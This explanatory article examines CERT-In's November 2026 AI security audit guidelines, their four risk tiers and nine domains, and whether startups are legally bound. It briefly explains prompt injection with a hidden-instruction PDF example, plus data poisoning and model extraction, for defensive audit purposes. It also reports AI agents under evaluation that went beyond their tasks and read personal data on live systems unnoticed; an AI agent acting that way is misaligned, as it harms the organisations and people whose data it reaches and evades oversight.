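# No startup exemption in CERT-In's November 2026 AI security audit guidelines

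## What is CERT-In, and what do its AI audit guidelines ask for?

On 4 November 2026, the Indian Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT-In), India's national cyber security agency, issued guidelines for auditing the security of AI systems. The requirements for high-risk and critical systems have no exemption or lighter standard for smaller firms or startups, according to Hindustan Times' *Cert-In issues AI security audit guidelines, sets 4-tier risk framework* (2026).

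CERT-In is India's national agency for responding to cyber incidents, a role given to it by Section 70B of the Information Technology Act, 2000. It is part of the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology and began work in 2004. It collects reports of attacks, warns organisations about newly found software weaknesses, coordinates the response to large incidents and publishes security guidance. According to PIB, the government's press office, CERT-In handled more than 2.94 million incidents and issued 1,530 alerts in 2025.

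It also oversees a market in security audits. According to the law firm AZB & Partners (2025), rules made under the Act in 2013 require CERT-In to provide services related to security assurance and audits. It does this largely by approving private firms as "empanelled auditors", of which PIB counted 231. The general manual for their work is CERT-In's *Comprehensive Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines* (2025), or the "2025 audit guidelines". They cover an audit from planning and scoping through to a follow-up check that the organisation has fixed what the auditor found, and they already list the audit of AI systems as a specialised type, according to Mondaq's *What do CERT-In's Cyber Security Audit Policy Guidelines 2025 mean*. The November 2026 document (the "AI audit guidelines") covers that type at length.

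India has no comprehensive AI statute for such a document to fit into. Narayanan, Gupta and Sakarya (2026), in *Cybersecurity 2026*, describe a patchwork of existing cyber security and data protection law and the AI governance guidelines that the ministry released in November 2025.

CERT-In has published the AI audit guidelines on its website under the title *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Security Auditing Guidelines*, linked from the menu beside its *Vulnerability* page. The account below relies on press reports, chiefly Business Standard's *Cert-In calls for AI security audits, six-hour incident reporting by firms* (2026), so CERT-In's own wording may be narrower or more detailed.

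### What an AI audit looks at that an IT audit does not

An ordinary IT security audit mostly covers the controls around a program. The auditor checks who can log in, whether staff have installed the latest patches, how the organisation encrypts its data, and whether a hired tester can break in from outside. These checks rest on the assumption, usually a safe one, that if the code is sound and only the right people can reach it, the program will do what its developers wrote.

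Machine learning weakens that assumption. A machine learning system's behaviour comes from its training data rather than from code that developers wrote line by line, and it varies with the text or images the system receives. An attacker can therefore do harm without breaking in. Someone who can add to the training data can plant examples that teach the model a wrong response (data poisoning). A customer with a valid account can send thousands of queries and use the answers to build a copy of the model (model extraction) or reconstruct personal records from its training data (model inversion). Anyone who can get a language model to read a document can hide instructions in it (prompt injection).

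Suppose an insurer uses a language model to read claims, and a claimant submits a PDF with an instruction to approve the payment hidden in white text on a white background. The claim might still go through even if an IT auditor found every server patched and every password strong. An auditor of the AI system would test the model with documents like this one, ask where its training data came from and who could have altered it, and check what the model can do after a successful attack, especially whether it can make payments or only recommend them.

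CERT-In gives a similar justification. In a passage that Business Standard quotes, it wrote that AI governance "cannot be addressed solely through ethical principles or conventional cybersecurity controls". Its list of necessary additions includes technical testing, human oversight, continuous monitoring and third-party assurance.

On 15 October 2026, the month before the guidelines, CERT-In issued an advisory, rated critical, on its *Advisories* page about intrusions by AI agents, meaning software that plans and carries out long tasks on its own. Several AI developers had told CERT-In that their models, while under research and evaluation, had gone beyond their assigned tasks and read business records, including personal data, on the live systems of Indian organisations. None of those organisations had noticed. Separately, criminals had used freely available agent tools to attack Indian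 targets for money, and had cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours.

CERT-In published the AI audit guidelines 20 days after the advisory, but the timing is the only evidence that the advisory led to the guidelines. The advisory concerns AI agents that attack an organisation from outside, while the guidelines concern the AI systems that an organisation runs itself. CERT-In also said that the weaknesses behind the intrusions were conventional. The agents got in through passwords and keys left exposed in configuration files and public code, which a competent IT audit ought to catch. The connection between the two documents is detection. An organisation that cannot tell that an agent has been reading its files cannot report or investigate the intrusion, and much of what CERT-In now wants from AI users concerns records and monitoring.

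### Four risk tiers

Organisations are to sort every AI system into one of four risk tiers: low, moderate, high or critical. The sector makes no difference. Business Standard lists the factors that decide the tier:

- the severity of an AI-related security incident;
- how far the model or agent makes decisions autonomously;
- the sensitivity, scale and exposure of the data involved;
- whether anyone can reverse the damage or recover the data.

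Most of these, as reported, describe an incident, but an organisation has to pick a tier before one happens. The sensible reading is that it should imagine a plausible bad incident and judge how serious that would be. The following table gives illustrative examples that do not come from CERT-In.

| Risk tier | Illustrative system | Why it might belong there |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A tool that suggests headlines for a company's internal newsletter | An editor makes the choice, the tool holds no personal data, and a bad headline does no lasting harm |
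| Moderate | A shop's chatbot that looks up orders but cannot change them | It takes no action of its own, but it can see names and addresses, and nobody can undo a leak |
| High | A lender's model that rejects loan applications with no human review | It decides alone, on financial records, and an applicant may lose a house before an appeal succeeds |
| Critical | An agent that switches lines on a regional power grid | It acts within seconds, and a failure could cut the supply to hospitals |

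The tier applies to the system, not the firm. One company could have a low tier for the newsletter tool and a high tier for the lending model, even if both used the same language model.

The reported factors do not include the size of the firm. Size may still matter indirectly through the scale of the data, since a startup with 300 customers exposes fewer people than a bank with 30 million. How much relief that offers depends on how CERT-In weighs the factors, and Business Standard's account gives no weights or thresholds. A two-person company whose software adjusts insulin pumps would presumably get no relief, because severity and autonomy would outweigh the small scale of its data.

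The press account does not specify who assigns each system's tier. If organisations classify their own systems, they have an incentive to choose a lower tier than the facts support, and an optimistic startup may do so in good faith. The tiers would then be only as reliable as the checks on those classifications.

Systems in higher tiers need deeper and more frequent audits, and the auditor must be more independent of the people who built the system. An audit could range from reading documents to having specialists attack the system for weeks, and the auditor could be a colleague from another department or an outside firm. The tier also determines how much documentation the organisation keeps, how closely people supervise the system, and what monitoring, reporting and assurance it needs.

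A system's risk tier probably determines the depth, frequency and independence of its audit, although Business Standard reports the reverse. If the audit determined the tier, a firm could lower its tier by commissioning a shallower audit, which would defeat the purpose. Business Standard also gives a separate, more sensible list of factors that decide the tier. Hindustan Times refers to compliance requirements "for high-risk and critical systems", which makes sense only if the requirements follow from the tier.

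### What applies at every tier

Audits are to cover nine domains, whatever the system's risk category. Business Standard names governance and accountability; the lifecycle, quality and privacy of data; the management of risks from the model itself; bias and fairness; and explainability, meaning whether people can work out why the system produced a given result. That is five to seven of the nine, depending on how the data items are grouped. The others might include technical testing, human oversight and incident response, which CERT-In mentions in its wider remarks, but that is a guess.

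Two of the domains named for the security audit, bias and fairness, go beyond security in the usual sense. A lending model can treat women worse than men with the same income without any breach or attack. Testing for bias takes different skills and data from penetration testing, so a firm that hires only a penetration tester will not complete the audit.

The fixed list also applies to low-tier systems, so the owner of the newsletter tool would still have to cover all nine domains, though perhaps in a page or two each. This work is negligible for a large company, but even light audits add up for a startup with a dozen small AI tools and nobody in charge of compliance. This burden is separate from the dispute over high-risk systems.

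Under the guidelines, government bodies and private firms are to report every AI-related security incident to CERT-In within six hours. The 2022 Directions, binding orders that CERT-In issued that April under Section 70B, already set a six-hour limit for reporting cyber incidents, which starts when the organisation notices the incident or hears of it from someone else. If AI incidents are timed the same way, the duty will have little effect in cases like those in the October advisory until an outsider tells the organisation.

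Organisations that conduct AI security audits are also to keep logs for 180 days, again the same period as in the 2022 Directions, and to synchronise the clocks of all the components of an AI system. Investigators need synchronised clocks to establish the order of events, because an AI agent typically involves a model on one server, a database on another and several outside tools. If the clocks disagree by three seconds, a database's release of customer records can appear in the logs before the malicious prompt that caused it.

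CERT-In also wants to ensure that training data, configurations, prompts and system changes can be "traced and independently verified throughout the AI ...". This may be the hardest of the common requirements for a small company to meet. Many startups build on a model that another firm trained and cannot see its training data. They can record their own prompts and settings, and any data they used to adjust the model, but for the rest they would depend on what the supplier is willing to disclose. The requirement matters more because the guidelines, as Business Standard describes them, cover companies that only use AI as well as those that develop it.

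CERT-In words the guidelines as requirements, and the press has described them that way. The wording doesn't settle whether they legally bind firms, because the document names no legal basis, start date or penalty, as Hindustan Times points out.

### Which firms count as startups and MSMEs

Indian law counts a firm as a startup only if the Department for Promotion of Industry and Internal Trade recognises it as one. To qualify, the firm must be no more than ten years old, and its turnover must not have exceeded ₹200 crore (₹2 billion) in any financial year since it began. It must also be working on something innovative, or on a business model that can grow quickly, and it must not have been split off from an existing business. In February 2026 the department raised the turnover limit from ₹100 crore to ₹200 crore and created a category for deep-tech startups, which do long and expensive research.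 These can be up to 20 years old, with turnover of up to ₹300 crore.

Micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs) are a separate category, defined by investment in plant, machinery or equipment and by turnover, excluding exports. A firm's age and innovation don't matter. The limits below have applied since 1 April 2025. To belong to a class, a firm must stay within both limits in its row.

| Class | Investment in plant, machinery or equipment | Annual turnover |
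|---|---|---|
| Micro | up to ₹2.5 crore | up to ₹10 crore |
| Small | up to ₹25 crore | up to ₹100 crore |
| Medium | up to ₹125 crore | up to ₹500 crore |

The two categories overlap only partly. A three-year-old company that sells speech-recognition software, with ₹4 crore in turnover and ₹1 crore in equipment, can be both a startup and a micro enterprise. A garment maker founded in 2001, with ₹60 crore in turnover and ₹15 crore in machinery, is a small enterprise but too old to be a startup. A 15-year-old software company with ₹2,000 crore in turnover falls into neither category.

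In the remaining case, a startup is not an MSME because it exceeds the investment limit. Its turnover can't disqualify it, since the ceiling for a medium enterprise is well above the one for a startup. For example, a six-year-old company that has bought ₹180 crore of AI processors and turns over ₹90 crore qualifies as a startup but not as an MSME. If it had rented the same computing power from a cloud provider, it could have been both. AI companies are unusually likely to be in this position, since few other young firms buy so much hardware so early.

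Many young companies have never applied for recognition and are startups only in the everyday sense. Hindustan Times uses the phrase "smaller firms or startups" without defining either term. The lack of definitions matters less for a rule that exempts no one than it would for a concession, which a firm that narrowly failed to qualify would miss out on.

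## What did CERT-In say about startups, and what reasons did it give?

Hindustan Times reported the no-exemption statement on 5 November, the day after CERT-In issued the AI audit guidelines. According to the summary above its story, CERT-In "emphasised" that the requirements for high-risk and critical systems are the same for everyone, with "no exemptions or relaxed standards for smaller firms or startups". The sentence paraphrases CERT-In without quoting it directly and names no official.

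The story also gives no chapter or clause for the statement. It could have come from the main text of the guidelines, a preface or an FAQ, or an official could have said it to reporters. The guidelines are the most likely source, since the story is about their contents. Within them, a numbered requirement would carry more weight than a remark in an introduction.

Even the word "emphasised" may reflect the newspaper's judgement of what was newsworthy. Business Standard's headline and summary from the evening of the release mention risk classification, six-hour reporting, monitoring and log retention, but not firm size.

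Whether an auditor can scale down the work depends on CERT-In's exact wording. If CERT-In wrote that being small is not in itself a ground for exemption, an auditor might still do less for another reason, such as a system having very few users. The auditor could not do so if CERT-In wrote that no organisation may reduce any requirement.

### Low-risk and moderate-risk systems

The statement covers only the top two of the four risk tiers. CERT-In may have limited it because the guidelines let smaller firms do less in the low and moderate tiers, and it wanted to stop them from claiming the same relief in the upper two. Or there may be no such relief, and CERT-In mentioned the upper tiers only because the requirements there are heavy enough for startups to ask for an exemption. The wording slightly favours the first explanation, since a rule that was the same in every tier would be easier to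 state without mentioning tiers, but this is weak evidence that smaller firms get relief in the lower tiers.

The nine audit domains and the six-hour reporting rule apply to every tier, so a small firm could hope for relief mainly in what varies between tiers, such as the depth of the audit and the independence of the auditor. It might be allowed to use an employee from another team as the auditor or to write a shorter report. Until CERT-In clarifies the point, a startup with only low-risk systems should plan for the ordinary low-tier requirements.

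If a concession exists, the line between the moderate and high tiers matters more for a small firm than for a large one. For example, if a startup let its moderate-tier shopping chatbot issue refunds without approval, the added autonomy might move the chatbot into the high tier. The startup would then face that tier's heavier requirements and lose its concession, while a large retailer making the same change would face only the heavier requirements.

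### Same duties, same depth or same deadlines?

"No relaxed standards" could mean that small firms have the same duties as large ones, must be audited in the same depth, or must meet the same deadlines. For example, a bank and a ten-person startup might each use a high-tier model to reject loan applications with no human review.

The text most clearly supports the reading that startups have the same duties as larger companies. If the requirements "apply uniformly", as Hindustan Times puts it, a startup with only ten employees can't use its size as a reason to skip the audit, leave out one of the nine domains or do without human supervision.

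The text also supports the same depth of audit for startups, though slightly less directly. If specialists had to attack the bank's model while the startup's auditor only read documents, the startup would have a relaxed standard in the ordinary sense of the phrase. Business Standard's account supports this reading, because it ties the depth, frequency and independence of an audit to the risk tier, not the firm.

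But audits of the same depth can take different amounts of work. The startup may have one model, one database and three people with access to them, whereas the bank's model may draw on dozens of older systems. An auditor could run the same kinds of tests on both and finish the startup's audit much sooner.

"Uniformly" in the paraphrase means that firms within the same tier face the same requirements. Requirements may still differ between the high-risk and critical tiers, so an agent that controls part of a power grid could need a more demanding audit than the loan model, whoever owns them.

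Deadlines are less clear, because the periods for reporting incidents and keeping logs already apply to firms generally. They would be the same for the startup and the bank even without the no-exemption statement.

The document doesn't say when firms must first comply. CERT-In could later give small firms an extra year to prepare and then hold them to the full standard. The reported wording doesn't settle whether that would be a temporary exemption or a transition period.

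### The reasons CERT-In gave

The statement, as reported, gives no reason for holding startups to the same standard as large companies. CERT-In's published reasons are only for AI audits in general.

CERT-In's main argument is still that AI needs more than ethical principles and conventional security controls. Its list of what else is needed also includes organisational accountability, incident response, and governance of data and models. CERT-In says the rules on logs and synchronised clocks are for "forensic readiness", the ability to reconstruct an incident afterwards.

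A reader could accept all of this and still favour a lighter audit for startups. The argument establishes, at most, that AI systems need a kind of scrutiny that an IT audit doesn't provide, and it leaves open how much of it a ten-person company should pay for.

CERT-In may have thought the lack of a startup exemption needed no separate defence. Firm size is not among the reported factors that decide a system's tier, so exempting startups would reintroduce a factor that the classification leaves out. This is an inference from the design of the tiers, and probably the simplest explanation of the rule.

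CERT-In does sometimes write separately for small firms. Its website offers 15 basic security controls written for MSMEs, so habit alone doesn't explain why the AI audit guidelines treat firms uniformly.

### Earlier warnings about suppliers and small firms

The closest thing to a rationale in CERT-In's earlier 2026 documents appears in a blueprint for defending against AI-assisted attacks, published on 25 May (CERT-In, 2026). CERT-In warned that a weakness in a single supplier, cloud service or AI integration could have a "cascading impact across interconnected environments", and said that organisations could no longer rely solely on periodic assessments.

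A 15-person startup might sell a fraud-detection model to 40 banks. An attacker who corrupted the model could affect all 40, so the startup's headcount is a poor guide to the possible damage. If the startup were exempt, each bank would rely on a system that had been scrutinized less than one it had built itself. CERT-In did not draw this conclusion about startups in the blueprint's warning, but it follows fairly naturally from it.

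CERT-In had also addressed small firms in a high-severity advisory on 26 April about cyber risks from frontier AI, meaning the most capable models. According to Mondaq's *Frontier AI Risk Defence*, the advisory applied to organisations, micro, small and medium enterprises (MSMEs), and individual users. Dhanam Online's *AI cyber threat alert*, which covers a CERT-In warning about AI-enabled attacks, lists measures such as fixing critical vulnerabilities within 24 hours. It notes that AI attack tools could hurt MSMEs disproportionately because these firms often lack advanced security resources.

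These warnings are about outside attackers. They show that CERT-In was considering small firms months before November, but not that it had decided how to audit their AI.

### The October intrusions

The October advisory on AI agents is the most obvious possible trigger. Hindustan Times' *The two kinds of AI attacker CERT-In flagged* (2026) describes the intruders as agents that strayed out of AI companies' safety tests and agents run by criminals.

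CERT-In learned of the incidents through disclosures from AI developers and its own forensic work and threat searches. The developers had discovered their agents' access in internal reviews. CERT-In wrote that none of the organisations in those cases had noticed the access, while Business Standard's *Cert-In advisory on AI calls for tighter cybersecurity controls* (2026) says "most" had not.

In the criminal campaign, some victims repaired only part of the damage, and the attackers returned within days on a larger scale. An auditor's follow-up check is meant to catch incomplete repairs, but an annual audit would come too late to stop a second attack that soon.

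The advisory only partly explains why CERT-In said startups would get no exemption. It supports the general case for better monitoring, but it gives no evidence that small firms did worse than large ones. CERT-In referred to the victims only as Indian organisations or entities and did not indicate their size, so it is unclear whether any were startups.

### eMudhra, PHP and the official's remark

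Two more security problems emerged within a week of the advisory. One involved eMudhra, a Bengaluru company that issues digital certificates, which browsers use to check that a website is genuine. Kumar (2026) reports in *CERT-In warns of security risk in eight eMudhra digital certificates* that CERT-In issued an advisory on 21 October about the private keys of eight certificate authorities linked to the company, six for website certificates and two for signing software. An authority uses its private key to sign certificates, so anyone who works out the key could create false ones that browsers might accept.

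eMudhra attributed the problem to a flaw that had produced weak keys alongside the strong ones it intended to create, according to IANS's *MeitY launches probe into eMudhra certificate incident; CERT-In issues mitigation advisory* (2026). A researcher had warned that someone could reverse-engineer the weak keys, possibly with the help of AI. The ministry opened an investigation. Its assessment, in the headline of Business Today's *Impact has been very limited* (2026), was reassuring, and eMudhra's Indian digital signature services were unaffected.

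The other problem was a set of flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs a large share of the world's websites, including those built with WordPress. Late on 21 October, after a global outage linked to the flaws, CERT-In told Indian organisations to install the patches. An expert at the security firm Sophos said organisations may not realise that a website or third-party product relies on PHP (Business Standard, *Govt plans cyber audit as digital fault lines emerge amid security breaches*, 2026).

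Neither incident was a failure of an AI system or was specific to startups. eMudhra was founded in 2008 and has issued more than 60 million certificates, so its case, if anything, shows that an established supplier can make a basic mistake that affects its customers. The PHP flaws could affect any organisation that used the language, though a small firm that paid a contractor to build its website may be less likely to know it needs the patch.

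An unnamed senior government official made the connection with small firms, telling Business Standard that all these incidents had shown that preparedness was weak among Indian enterprises, "especially among micro, small, and medium enterprises". The official said that some firms stored login details as plain text and that most passwords were still the installation defaults. The same report, on 22 October, said that the central government was likely to hold a high-level review of the damage soon. Business Today's *eMudhra, PHP security scare* (2026) repeated the official's remark the next day.

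This remark came 13 days before the AI audit guidelines, but it doesn't establish CERT-In's unstated reason for not exempting startups. The report doesn't identify the official as a member of CERT-In, and the remark is about passwords, not AI audits. It is also about MSMEs, a category that overlaps only partly with startups. An AI startup run by experienced engineers may handle its passwords better than an old manufacturing firm with no IT staff. Weak preparedness could just as well lead a government to offer small firms more help or more time.

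The timing also limits how much the October events can explain. Guidelines with four tiers and nine audit domains probably took more than a few weeks to write, so CERT-In had most likely started them before the first of these incidents became public. It could still have added or revised a sentence about startups late in the drafting. The blueprint's concern about suppliers came five months earlier and fits the rule better, because it gives a reason to disregard a firm's size, whereas the October reports mostly give reasons to improve security everywhere.

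## Is a startup legally bound to follow the guidelines?

A startup that doesn't commission an AI audit today is probably not breaking the law. Hindustan Times found that the guidelines cite no legal provision, set no start date and specify no consequence for organisations that ignore them. But some of the duties repeat the 2022 Directions, which bind startups, so a founder who treated the whole document as optional could commit an offence.

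The statement that startups have no exemption doesn't show that they are legally bound, because an exemption only frees a firm from a duty it would otherwise have. If the guidelines are voluntary, the statement means only that CERT-In recommends the same standard for a startup's high-risk system as for a bank's.

### Directions and guidelines

Section 70B, reproduced in Lawgist's *Indian Computer Emergency Response Team to serve as national agency*, lets CERT-In issue both guidelines and directions. Sub-section (4) lists CERT-In's functions, which include issuing "guidelines, advisories, vulnerability notes and white papers" on security practices and incident reporting. Sub-section (6) gives it the stronger power to call for information from, and give directions to, service providers, intermediaries, data centres, companies and "any other person".

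Under sub-section (7) of Section 70B, anyone who fails to supply the required information or comply with a direction faces up to a year in prison, a fine of up to ₹1 crore (₹10 million), or both. The section sets no penalty for a firm that ignores a guideline.

An amendment raised the maximum fine from ₹1 lakh (₹100,000) to ₹1 crore (₹10 million) on 30 November 2023, according to *Gazette Notifications regarding date of appointment* (2023), a memo from MeitY, CERT-In's parent ministry. Older guides, including CERT-In's (2022) FAQs on the Directions, give the lower figure. For a startup with ₹4 crore in annual turnover, the maximum rose from 0.25% of turnover to 25%. The same amendment removed prison terms for several other offences in the Act, such as an intermediary's failure to preserve records, but kept the prison term in Section 70B(7).

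Those amounts date from 2023. In April 2026, another statute, described in SCC Times' *Jan Vishwas (Amendment of Provisions) Act, 2026* (2026), replaced some criminal penalties in various laws with monetary ones, so a startup facing a case should check the current text.

Under sub-section (8), a court may take up the offence only on a complaint from an officer authorised by CERT-In, so a customer or competitor can't start a prosecution on its own. CERT-In can therefore decide whether to pursue a small firm that reports a few hours late, but the firm has no right to leniency.

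Section 45 of the Act also sets a penalty for breaches that have none of their own. It once covered only rules and regulations. The 2023 amendment set the penalty at up to ₹1 lakh, plus compensation of up to ₹10 lakh from a company to the person affected. It also added directions and orders, as MeitY's comparison of the old and new texts shows, but not guidelines, so Section 45 offers no obvious way to punish a startup that skips an AI audit.

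### Could the guidelines be a direction under another name?

CERT-In could argue that the guidelines are a direction in substance because they set out what companies "must" do. Sub-section (6) prescribes no title or format for a direction, and it exists "for carrying out" the functions in sub-section (4), which include issuing guidelines. The law firm JSA (2026) cites the two provisions together as the basis for CERT-In's directions, guidelines and advisories.

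CERT-In's practice counts against this. It named the legal basis of its 2022 directions in their title, *Directions under sub-section (6) of section 70B of the Information Technology Act*. Its website menu lists its Section 70B directions separately from its guidelines. In another 2026 document, addressed to technology suppliers, CERT-In called what it was issuing "guidelines / recommendations", which suggests that it doesn't always see much difference between the two words.

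The possibility of prison makes the argument weaker still, because courts generally read criminal provisions narrowly and a founder could fairly object that nobody can comply on time with a document that has no start date. Even stating the legal authority clearly, as the 2025 audit guidelines do, might not be enough, because authority to issue a guideline isn't the same as power to punish those who depart from it.

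CERT-In could quickly make the guidelines binding without a new Act of Parliament. It could issue a direction requiring every company with a high-risk AI system to follow them from a given date. It could also direct a single startup to have its model audited after an attack. The penalty in Section 70B(7) would then apply if the startup failed to comply with the direction, and the guidelines would detail what it had to do.

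### What the 2022 Directions require

The 2022 Directions took effect in the summer of 2022, with extra time for MSMEs. They apply to service providers, intermediaries, data centres, government bodies and any "body corporate". According to Internet Society's *Rebuilding Trust* (2022), a body corporate includes any company, firm or proprietorship, so the Directions cover practically every startup, whether or not the government recognises it as one. They do not cover private individuals, as a summary on Mondaq notes. A student who builds a chatbot as a hobby would have no duty to report an attack on it, but would have that duty once they started selling the chatbot through a business.

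A company doesn't have to finish investigating an incident before the six-hour deadline. Khaitan & Co (2022), another law firm, explains that the company may send whatever information it has by then and add the rest within a reasonable period. This matters for a startup with two engineers, who will probably spend those six hours trying to stop the attack.

The duty covers the types of incident listed in an annex to the Directions. One category is attacks and suspicious activity affecting systems, software or applications related to artificial intelligence and machine learning. Many AI incidents would also fall under other categories, such as data leaks and unauthorised access. If a lender's chatbot showed one borrower's income to another, the lender might have to report a data leak even though nobody had attacked the chatbot.

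Khaitan & Co point out that, under CERT-In's FAQs, an incident on the list must be reported only if it also meets certain criteria. These concern severe attacks on public infrastructure, data breaches and leaks, large-scale or frequent incidents, and danger to people. But FAQs can't amend a direction, so a cautious startup would report a borderline case.

According to Mondaq, if an attack affects both a bank and the startup that runs its fraud-detection model, whichever firm notices the incident should report it, and neither can transfer this duty to the other by contract. A firm can't refuse to report because it has promised its customer confidentiality, or make the other party indemnify it for failing to report.

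Under the Directions, firms must keep 180 days of system logs in India, as Conventus Law notes, and answer CERT-In's requests for information. They must synchronise their clocks with government time servers or with servers synchronised to them. Firms that serve users in India must name a contact person for CERT-In, and Khaitan & Co stress that this applies even to firms with no physical presence there.

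### Which duties are new?

The six-hour reporting limit predates the AI audit guidelines, but the guidelines, as Business Standard describes them, extend it to every AI-related security incident. A shop's public chatbot might receive dozens of messages a week that try to trick it into revealing its instructions. Few of these would have to be reported under the 2022 Directions. Whether the shop should report them under the guidelines depends on how CERT-In defines an incident. If failed attempts count, the shop would have extra reports to file, though it would face no penalty for not filing them.

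The log retention requirements also mostly predate the guidelines. Under the Directions, a startup already had to keep the logs of the servers that run its model. But the Directions, which CERT-In wrote seven months before the release of ChatGPT, don't explicitly require a company to log the prompts its model receives. Under the AI audit guidelines, a company should also be able to trace prompts, training data and changes to a model. A startup that keeps 180 days of server logs but no prompts may therefore satisfy the Directions and still fall short of the guidelines.

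The Directions already cover the clocks on a startup's own servers, while the guidelines refer to all the components of an AI system. If one component is a foreign company's model that the startup reaches over the internet, the startup can record when it sent each request and received each answer, but it can't set the supplier's clock.

The rest of the guidelines, as reported, is new as a general requirement. The 2022 Directions don't require a startup to assign its AI systems to risk tiers or have them audited in nine domains, and they contain no rules on bias or explainability. They also have no special requirements for high-risk systems, which the no-exemption statement is about. So the part of the guidelines that has drawn attention to startups has no visible legal force.

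Suppose a 12-person startup's model rejects loan applications with no human review, and at 10 a.m. an engineer notices that someone has used thousands of queries to extract borrowers' records. The startup should report this to CERT-In by 4 p.m., and CERT-In can seek a prosecution if the startup deliberately stays silent. But CERT-In would have no clear ground to seek a prosecution just because the startup had never put the model in a risk tier or hired an auditor.

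Failing to keep records could still hurt the startup after an attack. CERT-In may use Section 70B(6) to ask what the attacker sent and what the model returned, and refusing to answer is an offence. The law is less clear about a startup that can't answer because it never kept the records. The startup would at least be in an awkward position because it ignored published advice to keep them.

### Adoption by a sector regulator

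An industry regulator can use its own powers to order firms to follow a CERT-In guideline. The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) and the stock exchanges have already done this with the 2025 audit guidelines.

National Stock Exchange of India's *Cyber Security and Cyber Resilience Audit of Trading Members* (2026), a circular dated 22 April, requires stockbrokers to follow CERT-In's guidelines. CERT-In had not changed the guidelines, and the exchange acknowledged that they "are intended to serve as a reference" for auditors and the organisations they audit. But, citing a SEBI circular of August 2025, it told brokers that they "shall follow" them. An annex lists the financial penalties and disciplinary action for failings in the audit reports that brokers submit.

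The circular doesn't clearly do the same for the AI audit guidelines, which CERT-In issued more than six months later. Brokers must follow the 2025 audit guidelines "as published by CERT-In from time to time". That phrase would cover a new edition, but it would be hard to apply it to a separate document with a different title. A broader item requires auditors to list the applicable CERT-In guidelines and advisories that a broker has implemented. That item might cover the AI audit guidelines at the next audit, though the word "applicable" is open to argument. The item also applies only to the two larger size classes, "qualified" and "mid-size", and not to small brokerages.

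Few AI startups are stockbrokers, but many want to sell to brokers. The audit report must state how far the audit covered links with vendors' systems, so a broker's auditor may well ask a startup how it secures the trading model it supplies. The exchange can discipline the broker but not the startup, which gives the broker a reason to choose a supplier with better documentation.

The telecom regulator may soon create similar pressure. On 30 October 2026, five days before CERT-In's release, the Telecom Regulatory Authority of India (TRAI) published draft guidelines on AI in telecom networks and services. According to IANS's *TRAI releases draft guidelines on responsible use of AI in telecommunication networks* (2026), the stated purpose was to have the telecom sector apply the government's general AI governance guidelines consistently. This is an earlier stage of the same process, in which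 a regulator turns general advice into rules for one industry.

Under the draft, an operator such as Airtel or Jio would sort its AI systems into three risk levels and check that each one works correctly and fairly before using it. For example, a system that manages network traffic could be high-risk because a wrong decision might cut off mobile service in an area (Kumar, 2026, *TRAI proposes AI safety panels at telecom firms*). Operators would also report serious AI incidents to TRAI, but the draft sets no deadlines and doesn't define which incidents are serious (Free Press Journal, *Human Oversight, Incident Reporting Mandatory*).

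The most important part for startups is that operators would be "directly answerable" for failures even in AI systems they buy from vendors, according to Hindustan Times' *TRAI wants telcos to report serious AI failures to the regulator* (2026). The draft was open for comment until 27 November and isn't binding. Even a final version would apply to licensed telecom companies, so a startup that sold them software would be affected only through its customers.

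### Customers' contracts

An operator that is answerable for a supplier's model will want evidence that the model is safe, and it could use the standard CERT-In has just published. Its contract might require the startup to pass an audit under the AI audit guidelines each year. This is a prediction, since neither TRAI's draft, as reported, nor the guidelines require such a clause. But the clause would be easy to write, and a cautious legal department would have little reason to write its own test.

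A contract can fill the gaps Hindustan Times found by setting a date for the first audit, naming the risk tier and stating what happens if the startup fails. The operator could then withhold payment, end the contract or sue for damages without CERT-In's involvement. The terms could also be stricter than the guidelines, for instance by requiring an outside auditor for a moderate-risk system.

Customers' contract clauses will probably affect many startups sooner than any direction from CERT-In. A company with three large customers can't easily refuse a clause that all three want. The pressure will depend on what a startup sells and to whom. A startup that supplies fraud detection to banks should expect such clauses, while one that sells a photo-editing app to the public has no large customer to impose them.

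A court or regulator might also use the guidelines as evidence of what a careful company does. India Briefing's *How Do India's IT Act and DPDP Act Apply to Businesses* (2026) places AI data security under both the Information Technology Act and the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, 2023. The latter requires reasonable security safeguards for personal data, a duty that the government is phasing in. If an attack leaked borrowers' records from the lending model, the borrowers' lawyers could cite the guidelines and ask why the startup had never tested for it. Because the guidelines aren't binding, the startup could answer that it had protected the data in another way.

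The table below shows the legal position in early December 2026. A duty is "enforceable" if someone could take legal action against a startup for failing to perform it.

| Duty | Source | Enforceable against a startup today? |
|---|---|---|
| Report serious listed incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours | 2022 Directions | Yes, by prosecution under Section 70B(7) |
| Report all other AI-related security incidents within six hours | AI audit guidelines | Probably not |
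| Keep system logs for 180 days and synchronise the firm's own clocks | 2022 Directions | Yes, by prosecution under Section 70B(7) |
| Give CERT-In information that it asks for | Section 70B(6) | Yes, by prosecution under Section 70B(7) |
| Assign risk tiers, audit the nine domains and keep traceable records of data and prompts | AI audit guidelines | Probably not, unless a contract or regulator requires it |
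| Meet the uniform requirements for high-risk and critical systems | AI audit guidelines | Probably not, unless a contract or regulator requires it |
| Follow the 2025 audit guidelines | Stock exchange circular | Only if the startup is a broker that the circular covers |
| Answer for failures of AI bought from vendors | TRAI's draft | No; it is a draft, and it is addressed to telecom companies |

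## What would a startup with a high-risk system have to do?

A hypothetical startup sells credit scores to 12 banks and finance companies. It has 25 employees, ten of them engineers, and earns ₹8 crore a year by scoring 800,000 loan applications at ₹100 each. A lender sends it an applicant's bank statements. A language model, which the startup rents over the internet from a foreign developer, reads the statements and lists the applicant's income, rent and debts. A smaller model, which the startup trained on past loans, turns the list into a score. When a score falls below the lender's cut-off, the lender's software rejects the application and no human looks at it.

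Apart from the 2022 Directions, little of what follows is enforceable today. The startup would do the rest because a lender's contract required it, or because its founders expected CERT-In to make the guidelines binding. Press reports on the AI audit guidelines describe what an audit covers but not how auditors carry it out. The best guide to the procedure is CERT-In's 2025 audit guidelines. CERT-In says these are binding on empanelled auditors and on audited organisations "covered under the relevant provisions", but it doesn't explain that phrase.

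### The risk tier

The startup's system probably belongs in the high tier. An attacker who tampered with it could get fraudulent loans approved and honest applicants refused at 12 lenders at once, so an incident would be severe. But it wouldn't endanger lives, and the lenders could go back to ordinary credit checks within a day or so, so the critical tier seems too high. The system has a lot of autonomy, because nobody reviews a refusal. The data are sensitive, cover hundreds of thousands of people, and pass through a foreign company's servers. The harm would be only partly reversible, because the startup can rescore a wrongly refused applicant but can't take back a leaked bank statement.

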